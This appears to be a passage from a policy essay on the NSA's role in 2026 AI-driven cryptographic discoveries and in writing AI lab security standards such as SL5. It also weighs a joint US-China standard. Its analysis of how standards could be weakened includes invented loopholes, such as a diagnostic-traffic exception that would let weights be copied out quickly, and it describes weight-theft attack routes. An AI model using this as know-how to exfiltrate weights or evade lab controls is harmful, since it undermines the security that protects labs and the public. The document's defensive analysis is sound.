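The staff's finding on research grants was less reassuring. Critics had accused the NSA of pressing the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research, to refuse money for cryptography. The staff found no such pressure, but some NSA officials had told the NSF they were concerned about certain grants and suggested that the NSA help review the proposals. The NSF agreed because it thought nobody else in government was competent to judge them, though it remained willing to fund good work. Even so, applicants might have seen the NSA's concern as pressure, since the agency was also reviewing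 proposals.

The staff thought the vague export rules did unintended harm by creating "an uncertainty which in itself is not conducive to creative scholarly work". They asked Congress to clarify the rules and recommended that the two agencies discuss giving the NSA a formal role in peer review. Biham and Shamir later did their work in Israel, where neither the NSF nor American export rules could easily have stopped them.

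### Two sets of discoveries in 2026

By 2026, AI companies had secret knowledge similar to what IBM and the NSA once had about DES. That autumn, people learned of two sets of AI discoveries about cryptography within a few days of each other and often confused them.

| | Lattice results | Undisclosed findings |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic, using AI | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately, while testing unreleased models |
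| What is public | The full papers, since 30 November 2026 | Only that the findings exist |
| What they affect | Structured lattices, the basis of the new standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Some cryptography now in use, which no official has named |
| What an attacker needs | An enormous quantum computer | Not stated |
| Public outside review | Yes, which found no practical break | None |

Anthropic had the lattice results checked before publishing them. It privately showed them to several cryptographers in November, according to Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026). The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside experts, released its assessment on the same day as the papers. It found that the new attack would take more computation than known attacks on ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Steven Bellovin writes in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption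 Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that the attack has little immediate practical relevance without a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe". Anthropic said, however, that it was somewhat less confident in the mathematics over the long run.

The undisclosed findings caused the alarm. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks about them had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI models, that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration then asked them to pause the work.

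VandeHei could not tell whether all three companies had complied. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three had, in a story Geo News republished as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One source said Anthropic had been on hold since October. Google's cryptography research nearly stopped in November.

On 2 December, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). They added that the discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms such as ML-KEM. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency told operators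 to inventory their public-key algorithms, deal with equipment that can't be updated, and move to the latest version of TLS. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, backed the call the same day, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

The next day NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the research "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. The quoted phrase appears to refer to the published lattice papers. NIST did not name any weakened algorithm, although it writes the civilian standards and most users would look to it for that information. It promised a faster timetable for retiring older algorithms.

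On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses had "always existed", had nothing to do with the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They also said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.

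Reuters reported the following day that the NSA was considering stricter and more lasting controls. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in algorithms, and the NSA would see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

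The NSA responded on 8 December that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It said it was working with the companies to protect them from foreign spies. In the quoted passages, the NSA doesn't directly deny a pause limited to cryptography or mention clearances or a first look. The companies and the government have both confirmed that the discoveries exist. The evidence for the pause is good but comes mostly from anonymous sources, and the claims about the proposed rules depend on Reuters' two sources.

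### Which systems are weaker?

Outsiders have had to work out from the NSA's advice which algorithms the findings affect. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the NIST standard P-256 and Bernstein's Curve25519, are probably "broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Valsorda thinks a 384-bit curve or RSA may be acceptable for a while. Bellovin agrees that some curves are now suspect, and takes the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that the AI systems have made no progress on factoring. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken.

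Some of the NSA advice that looks like a clue may simply repeat old policy. The agency removed 256-bit curves from its approved list for national security systems in 2015, and its 3,072-bit minimum for RSA isn't new either.

"Broken" is also a very elastic word. The best public method for finding the secret behind a point on a sound 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, and cryptographers would call the curve broken if someone found a substantially faster one. On a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second, the difference looks like this:

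| Steps needed | Time on that machine |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | 10 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | 2 weeks |

The public statements are consistent with either an attack that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps or one that takes 2⁸⁰. The first would be a major scientific result but would not expose anyone's messages yet, while the second would put at risk any user whose traffic interested a rich government.

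### Time to migrate

Supporters of control want to give users time to replace weak algorithms. Earlier in the year, the US government moved its deadline for finishing the post-quantum migration from 2035 to 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish migrating their systems in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended. Publishing a practical attack before then would let anyone with enough computing power use it against people who had not yet switched.

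Publishing the attack would also let eavesdroppers read messages they have already recorded, whereas secrecy would give some of those messages time to lose their value.

Supporters of control also worry about theft. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and build on it. A mathematical method is easy to steal, and a thief who has it doesn't need the model that found it.

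OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called cryptography a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Knodel argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, though she doesn't defend the proposed restrictions.

The NSA's secrecy in 2026 is easier to defend than the secrecy about DES. The agency never warned FEAL's users that anything was wrong, but in 2026 it publicly told people to replace their algorithms and withheld only the details. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

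However, a pause may not last long enough to cover the migration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, supports letting the government decide, but estimates that stopping the three leading companies would gain only a few months to a year or two. That might be enough for well-prepared companies, but not for a government whose target is 2030. He also points out that a rival who stole a model's weights could use the model to search for the attacks again, so keeping the findings secret achieves little unless the weights are guarded too.

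### "A monopoly over math"

The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the restrictions would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that governments have restricted some mathematics for decades and can largely do so in practice.

Both could be right, because supporters of a pause need a delay rather than a permanent monopoly. The length of that delay depends on how quickly someone else finds the same attack. Outsiders published differential cryptanalysis 16 years after IBM learned of it. No one published the flaw in SHA-0 until three years after NIST issued the NSA's correction. In 2026 two companies separately found weaknesses within a period they describe only as "recent months". They had similar models, so this is a poor measure of how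 soon a Chinese company might follow. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones, while Mowshowitz expects Chinese models to take about 12 months to make such discoveries. Anthropic alone had already paused for nearly two months.

A pause also stops the search for weaknesses in the algorithms that people are now rushing to adopt. Altman himself noted that designers of new algorithms have to look for attacks on them, and that those attacks may work on older algorithms too. Blaze (2026), who found the flaw in Clipper's access system, wrote on the day the lattice papers appeared that "we can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers."

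Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser welcomes coordination with security agencies and caution about disclosure, but objects to slowing discovery itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her distinction between discovery and disclosure is still useful. Companies could withhold the details of an attack and keep testing the replacements while their users migrate.

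Security clearances would also be a problem because American AI companies employ experts from many countries, who would need exemptions or have to leave the work to American colleagues. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own results if the government classified those results. The public learned about differential and linear cryptanalysis from Israeli and Japanese researchers.

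Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, cites Clipper and Dual EC as reasons to distrust the NSA with such powers. Both involve access that the government designed for itself, so they don't show that it would mishandle someone else's discovery. They are more relevant to the proposal to give the NSA a first look at such discoveries. The companies had been talking to the government since the summer, and the public heard nothing until December. There is no evidence that the NSA used the findings in the meantime, but if a rule gave it a first look without a deadline for warning users, the agency could quietly use an attack instead of warning them.

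### Did the NSA already know?

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) asks whether the NSA had found these weaknesses years earlier and kept them secret. The agency is said to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, and the Snowden files revealed very little about what its codebreakers could do. If it did know, an earlier warning could have prevented a rushed and expensive migration. Soghoian thinks the government's procedure for disclosing flaws favours secrecy, and doubts that it covers mathematical attacks at all.

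The agency's past advice on elliptic curves doesn't settle this. According to Bellovin, it urged people in 2005 to move from RSA to elliptic curves. It approved P-256 for American secrets at the time, which suggests that it didn't know of a practical attack or was sure that nobody else would find one. In 2015 it dropped P-256 from its own list and told partners who had not yet switched to save their money for post-quantum algorithms, giving quantum computers as its reason. It might have done the same if it had secretly found a weakness in 256-bit curves, or if it simply wanted a larger security margin.

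VandeHei writes that the companies' reports "spooked" the NSA. That could mean the mathematics was new to the agency, or that the agency had known it for years and was alarmed to see private companies catch up.

### What disclosure would settle

Officials could name the affected algorithms and say roughly how much computation an attack would take, without publishing any method. That would answer the most urgent question and let banks and hospitals choose what to replace first. At present they have to decide which rumours to believe, and Soghoian warns that panicked upgrades can bring down important systems. Naming the algorithms would also show rivals where to look, but Valsorda's guess has been public since 2 December, so most of that harm has probably been done.

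The companies could also prove their ability without revealing their method. Outsiders could choose two random points on an elliptic curve somewhat smaller than the ones in use, and ask for the number that multiplies the first point to give the second. Anyone could check the answer with a single multiplication. If no known method could have found it in the time allowed, the company must have a better method.

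Publishing the full method once most users have migrated would show whether the weakness is related to the unexplained seeds that the NSA used to generate P-256. If the attack works equally well on Curve25519, which doesn't depend on those seeds, the NSA didn't create the weakness by choosing them. This would fit the companies' statement that the flaw is in the underlying mathematics.

None of this would reveal when the NSA first knew. The companies can date their own discoveries, but only the NSA's files could show when it made any earlier ones. The agency has been slow to open such files before. More than fifty years after IBM submitted DES, it still hasn't said when it discovered differential cryptanalysis.

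## How AI lab security standards are written and where a weakness could enter

The AI models that found weaknesses in cryptography in 2026 are worth stealing. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Several groups are therefore writing security standards for AI labs, and the NSA has some influence on them.

A lab security standard has to be a long list of controls on people, buildings, networks and hardware, because a thief needs only one way in. A study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, identified 38 kinds of attack on model weights, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The DES cipher, by contrast, fits in a short document, and any two programs that follow it correctly produce the same output from the same input and key.

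*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the study's lead author, Nevo, lists these attacks, which range from password guessing to bribery and armed break-ins. They include "intentional backdoors in algorithms, protocols, or products", so a lab that follows RAND's advice already has to consider weaknesses like the one in Dual EC.

### Five levels of attacker

RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should stop.

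| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations on ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state organisations on their top-priority operations |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker at the highest level as comparable to 1,000 people who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, know techniques years ahead of published research, and can use access their state has built up over decades. The NSA fits this description as well as any foreign agency, so if it helps write an SL5 standard, it is helping labs keep out an attacker like itself.

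### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project within the Institute for Security and Technology, published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. The draft lists six authors and credits contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and from Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director. It includes a disclaimer that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. Version 0.1 focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips, so that labs could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

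The draft builds on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US government agencies and their contractors use. Many of these controls contain blanks. For example, one requires two people to approve certain actions but lets each organisation choose which ones. The SL5 Standard is an "overlay", meaning it repeats NIST's wording, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance.

Its most distinctive control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. These computers sit in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building. Hardware at the edge of the enclave caps the outgoing data rate, so the cap should hold even if a thief has taken over every computer inside. This works because weights take up far more space than the text a model writes. For example, a model with a trillion one-byte weights occupies a terabyte, while a 1,000-word answer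 takes about six kilobytes.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the weights | Answers the link can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million bits a second | 22 hours | About 2,000 a second |
| 1 million bits a second | 3 months | About 20 a second |
| 10,000 bits a second | 25 years | One every 5 seconds |

The draft leaves each lab to set the number for its own cap, based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. A lab that serves millions of customers from inside an enclave would want a high cap. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave.

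Another control requires two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one must belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. A lab can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between the two approvers, much as the government planned to split the keys of Clipper chips. But private companies cannot investigate employees as deeply as a government can. The draft leaves open whether private vetting is enough for SL5 or labs will need the government's help.

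For links between buildings, the draft requires two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers. Each must contain a cryptographic module validated at Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the current standard. The draft takes the two-device idea from NSA guidance called the "Rule of Two". It adds that "Type 1" devices, which the NSA certifies for government users and their contractors, may be preferable if a lab can get them.

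The racks in the enclaves must also meet an NSA specification for shielding, or an equivalent. Computers emit faint radio signals, and a nearby spy may be able to extract information from them. The specification requires the enclosure to weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, which reduces their power ten-billionfold. Several requirements in the SL5 Standard therefore depend on the NSA's advice or certification, although the agency did not publish the standard.

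### What NIST and the companies are writing

In July 2026 NIST released its own draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which compares AI data centres with the supercomputers for which NIST already has security guidance. It identifies threats and recommends some basic measures, and NIST intends to develop fuller guidelines from it. The draft covers only the computing environment. A related project will deal with buildings, power and cooling, staff and suppliers, which account for much of what an SL5 lab would have to protect.

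Guo and Tomlinson both work at NIST, Guo in the Information Technology Laboratory and Tomlinson in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The draft doesn't list the NSA as a co-author, although the law generally requires NIST to consult the agency on security standards. NIST took public comments until 25 September and warned that it might have to release them under freedom-of-information law. Outsiders can therefore learn much more about who asked for a change than they could with Dual EC. NIST is also preparing SP 800-53 overlays for AI systems, which will cover model weights and other components.

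The companies are writing a third set of rules. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and report to an independent board committee. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

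The accord had no dates until December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now committed to put minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own minimum. The controls that Mascellino describes mostly concern what a model might do, such as hacking into other systems, so a company could adopt them without protecting its weights against a foreign state.

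The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the NSA and the other US intelligence agencies, chairs the government task force that agreed on the dates with the companies. An intelligence official can therefore observe the process, but there is no public evidence that the NSA is drafting the companies' standards.

### The NSA's part in testing unreleased models

The NSA has a much clearer role in testing AI models than in writing rules to protect them. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, NIST's AI institute set up a government taskforce on AI and national security in November 2024 and still leads it. The NSA was a founding member. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA a leading role of its own.

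Under the order, the NSA and other agencies develop secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the NSA's director consults several other officials, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The government asks the developers of those models for up to 30 days' access before they give the models to other trusted partners. Developers can refuse this request, but no company can opt out of the NSA's benchmarking, according to Breaking Defense (2026). NIST has only a consulting role in designing the tests and the access programme, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

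A presidential memorandum issued three days later tells the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments to work with companies on protecting data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that this work could include joint testing and technical support, and warns that attackers may target the model details the government collects.

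The administration finished the testing framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all models, but he did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In September, the group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the undisclosed framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results.

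The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standard. These centres don't depend on money from AI companies, but many already work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would find it easier to catch errors in the standard than to resist the agency's wishes.

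The NSA is also a customer of the AI labs. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that it was using Mythos, an Anthropic model, and Defense One (2026) describes plans for its analysts to use AI more widely. An agency that relies on American models has a strong reason to keep rivals from stealing or sabotaging them. Early access also lets the agency learn before most others what a model can do, including which weaknesses it can find in everyone else's software.

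### Five places where a weakness could enter

No public evidence shows that anyone has weakened the SL5 Standard, SP 800-239 or the companies' rules. The comparison here analyzes how someone could weaken them, based on the cryptographic cases. The sample clauses are invented, except the second, which paraphrases the SL5 draft.

| Cryptographic case | Counterpart in a lab standard | Sample clause | Who could notice the problem? |
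|---|---|---|---|
| The 56-bit DES key | The chosen attacker level | "Labs must reach SL3." | Any reader |
| The supplied point Q | A required component | Encryption devices must contain modules validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 3 | A few specialists, if they can examine the design |
| The rule tying FIPS validation to the supplied points | A rule that only certified products count | "Only Type 1 devices satisfy this control." | Suppliers and engineers who want to use something else |
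| The March 2007 change to Dual EC | A late exception | "The data limit does not apply to diagnostic traffic." | Anyone who can compare the drafts |
| The NSA's reported payment to RSA | A condition in a contract | "The lab will use the device's default settings." | The parties to the contract |

A low attacker level is easy to see in a standard, as the short DES key was. A low level or a short key can be a reasonable compromise between security and cost, but can become inadequate with time. Nevo expects AI to make attackers with few resources more capable, so a criminal group may eventually do what only a state can do today. A standard that stays at SL3 would then protect labs less each year, even if they all followed it perfectly.

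Outsiders can see the attacker level but may not see the numbers a lab uses to meet it. Two labs could both say they limit the data leaving their enclaves, even if a thief could copy the weights in a day at one and would need years at the other. The companies' own minimum standards raise the same problem, because none of the reported commitments requires them to publish the details.

The SL5 draft requires two encryption devices from different manufacturers. This would protect a link if one manufacturer had made a mistake or planted a backdoor, but not necessarily if the flaw were in a specification both devices shared, because the draft does not require different algorithms or random-number generators. If both devices followed a NIST standard with a weakness like Dual EC's, an eavesdropper might be able to break the encryption on both. Requiring independent designs as well as independent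 manufacturers would reduce this risk.

Someone who broke the encryption on a link between buildings could read research traffic, but would need another way to get a full copy of the weights. The draft bars direct network links between Weight Enclaves and requires any transfer too large for the data cap to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that even several validated devices in series may not secure a long-distance link against a state.

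Certification can make such a problem worse by stopping labs from choosing something better. The FIPS requirement in the SL5 draft is a minimum, so a lab can add a third layer of encryption that it trusts more. The invented clause in the table would make the certified device the only way to meet the control. Engineers would probably object, but an agency could reasonably reply that uncertified products are often worse. Certification also gives limited reassurance about the product itself. OpenSSL and Juniper's firewalls both had random number generators that were validated but broken.

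A short exception in a standard can undo a strong control. If an exception let diagnostic traffic leave an enclave at 10 billion bits a second, a thief could disguise the weights as diagnostic files and copy a terabyte in about 13 minutes. The person who proposed the exception might only have wanted to repair machines faster. Reviewers can catch such exceptions by comparing drafts and asking who requested each change, but the SL5 draft lists its contributors without showing which clauses they proposed. The draft also relies on outside documents, including government rules for secure rooms, so someone could change what a control requires by editing one of those documents instead of the standard.

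Procurement can make optional guidance mandatory for labs. The law firm alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) says that federal contracts already require companies to implement SP 800-53, and that SP 800-239 may become a contract requirement too. This process is fairly open, because companies can read the publication and object before they bid.

A classified contract is much harder for outsiders to examine. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic and the government were finalising one to let the NSA keep using the company's products, and that the White House wanted it to be a template for other companies. The reported terms include a ban on using the model on Americans' data, but no condition on how Anthropic protects its weights. The contract is therefore an example of a possible route for introducing a weakness, not evidence that anyone has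 used it.

### Where the comparison fails

Dual EC spread to dozens of software libraries, but only a few companies train the most advanced models, in a limited number of buildings. Each company could afford to send its own experts to inspect the locks, measure the shielding and try to smuggle data past the cap. These tests cannot prove that a site is secure, but they can reveal a broken control that no one would find by reading the standard.

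A lab can also exceed the standard on its own, whereas both ends of a TLS connection have to change algorithms together. A lab that considers a data limit too generous can lower it immediately, and one that distrusts a supplier's encryption device can put another in front of it. Most of the controls also overlap, so a thief who bribes an employee still has to get past the second person and then the data limit. Someone who knew the secret number behind Dual EC, by contrast, could often read a connection without defeating any other protection.

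The NSA's incentives are also different for AI lab standards. A weakness in shared cryptography could help the agency read foreign messages, but if only American labs follow a security standard, weakening it would mostly expose technology the agency wants to protect and use. The agency would have more to gain if foreign labs adopted the standard too, or if it wanted to watch American labs without their knowledge.

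These differences matter least for chips. Many labs buy their AI chips from the same few suppliers, and outsiders cannot easily inspect them. The SL5 draft tells labs to test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, for example by checking that they won't run unsigned code. Such tests would catch a protection that doesn't work, but probably not a hidden function that responds only to a secret command. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacture could bypass all the other security mechanisms. They say that new hardware protections take years to develop, so a lab that discovered such a backdoor might have to keep using the chips until replacements were ready.

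## Should rival states write AI lab security standards together?

If American and Chinese labs followed the same security standard, each country's agencies could use a weakness in it to get into the other's labs. But both governments have reason to fear that terrorists will get hold of an advanced model, and in 2026 they began formal talks on AI risks.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

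Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that in May they agreed their governments should hold a dialogue on AI.

The idea of a joint US-Chinese effort to keep advanced models from terrorists comes mainly from one official's account of a plan. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an essay republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC in May that the two countries would set up a protocol for this. American media also reported that misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors was on the summit's agenda, but Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper noted in The Wire China in June that this had no official confirmation.

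On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). The leaders approved a version of this system that week. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a communication channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November. The White House's wording, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same. Neither passage mentions terrorists, model weights or lab security. ABC News' *China and the US agree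 to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the Shenzhen summit, he said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination on AI safety and human control but records no agreement on either.

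In the official statements, the two countries promise only to talk and to warn each other about incidents, but some news sites described a firmer deal. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) announced an agreement in its headline, but in the story Trump told NBC that the leaders had not discussed what the minimum would be. The evidence for the protocol on terrorists is Bessent's remark in May. Trump and Xi may return to the subject in mid-December, when they are due to meet in Miami.

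American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the Geneva meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. A lab security standard would need engineers from both sides, and the engineers who know most about how a state steals model weights probably work for, or advise, an agency that does it.

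### What treaty proposals say about weights

GCSP's essay supports a proposed global compact on extreme AI risks, which the Strategic Foresight Group planned to launch in Geneva in July 2026. The compact would cover the most powerful models, roughly those that take at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations to train. The essay recommends testing these models before release and reporting serious incidents within about 72 hours. It suggests including "unauthorized model weight exfiltration", which means copying the weights out of the lab without permission, among those incidents. California already requires companies to report such thefts.

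Reporting a theft cannot bring the weights back, but it would give the other government time to look for the thief and strengthen its own defences. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an incident channel doesn't require the two sides to trust each other first. But the victim has to notice the theft, and Juniper took years to notice its intruder. The channel also works badly when the other state is the suspect, because an American lab that reported a theft to Beijing might be telling the thief that the theft had been discovered.

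Other proposals deal with what models do rather than how labs guard them. *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue. In it, Chan suggests common limits on how much models help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, so that attackers cannot switch to the less restricted country's models. Loke and Casper want shared standards for open-weight models, which anyone can download. None of these proposals includes specific instructions for protecting a lab's weights, so negotiators who wanted a joint security standard would have to write most of it themselves.

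### The case for a detailed joint standard

A stolen model can run anywhere, so each country's safety depends partly on the other country's worst-protected lab. As an invented example, suppose each country has five labs with models worth stealing, and each lab has an independent 1% chance a year of losing one to a criminal or terrorist group.

| Who improves security | Yearly risk at each improved lab | Chance that at least one of the ten labs loses a model |
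|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 9.6% |
| One country's labs | 0.1% | 5.4% |
| Both countries' labs | 0.1% | 1.0% |

One country can make its own labs ten times safer and still remove less than half of the risk. The rest depends on labs it does not control, so it has a selfish reason to help its rival's labs keep thieves out.

A detailed standard would help more than a general promise. A lab with little experience guarding secrets could follow it step by step, and an auditor could check a required data limit more easily than a promise to be secure. The agencies could also contribute what they know about real attacks, as the NSA did with its correction to SHA. If they kept the best advice for labs in their own country, thieves would target the other country's labs.

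However, terrorists don't need to steal a model whose weights are published. Loke and Casper write that open-weight models have consistently trailed the best closed ones by only a few months, and that 41% of the models downloaded from Hugging Face, the largest Western site for sharing them, come from Chinese companies. Even perfect security would therefore keep a capability from terrorists only until someone published a model that matched it. Those few months might still matter a great deal if, for example, companies used them to fix software that the new model could break into.

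A joint standard could also threaten China's industrial strategy. A clause that required labs to keep the weights of all advanced models secret would stop Chinese companies from publishing theirs. Chinese policymakers value open models partly because they soften the effect of American export controls on chips, according to Loke and Casper. Beijing might reasonably see the clause as another export control. The simplest solution is to exempt models that a lab has decided to publish, but then the standard would do nothing about open-weight models.

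The shared interest also weakens as the attacker gets stronger. On RAND's scale, SL3 is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders, which probably covers most terrorists. Both agencies could sincerely want every lab to reach SL3, because either could still get in with the resources of a major state. They would disagree about SL4 and SL5, which are meant to keep out agencies like themselves. A standard set at SL3 would also keep out fewer attackers over time, as the 56-bit DES key did.

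### The case for agreeing only on outcomes

States could instead agree on a result and let each lab decide how to achieve it. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan, recommends cooperation that is "incremental and modular", starting with similar safety practices that each country adopts separately. Qi writes about limits on dangerous answers, but the approach would suit lab security too.

For example, the two states could agree that copying a model's weights over the lab's outgoing connections must take at least a year, even if a thief controls every computer inside. A one-terabyte model is 8 × 10¹² bits and a year is about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the lab would have to keep its outgoing data below about 250,000 bits a second. A lab whose model was four times as large could allow a million bits a second. A lab that used its model only for internal research could disconnect the building. All three labs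 could meet the same target without using the same equipment, cipher or supplier.

This makes it hard for an agency to hide a weakness in the standard. It could argue for a week instead of a year, but any reader could see that the requirement was weaker. If one country's method failed, the other country's labs would not fail for the same reason. Neither side would have to describe its best defences to the other.

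The disadvantage is that outcomes are hard to check. Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor to Chan's collection, doubts that AI can be regulated as easily as nuclear technology, because computers lack a large and distinctive physical footprint. Data centres for the biggest models are easier to find than ordinary computers, but a satellite can't measure a data limit. Inspectors would have to go inside, and a Chinese inspector testing the limit at an American lab would also learn where its cables leave the building. Each country could use its own auditors and share only the results, but a government that wanted to cheat could order its auditors to pass a lab.

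Some outcomes are also too vague to test. If hired burglars fail to steal the weights, the lab may be secure or the burglars may have been incompetent. An outcome like "resists a crime syndicate" therefore needs measurable parts, such as how long the weights take to copy. The more of these the states agree on, the closer they come to writing a detailed standard after all.

### The case against drafting together

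Opponents of joint drafting think each side's agency would use the work to keep the other side's labs easy to break into. The fear is reasonable given the NSA's record with standards, and the two governments already accuse each other openly. On 8 September 2026, less than three weeks before the Washington agreement, the NSA and two other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their output, as Lim and Kok reported. China called the accusation groundless.

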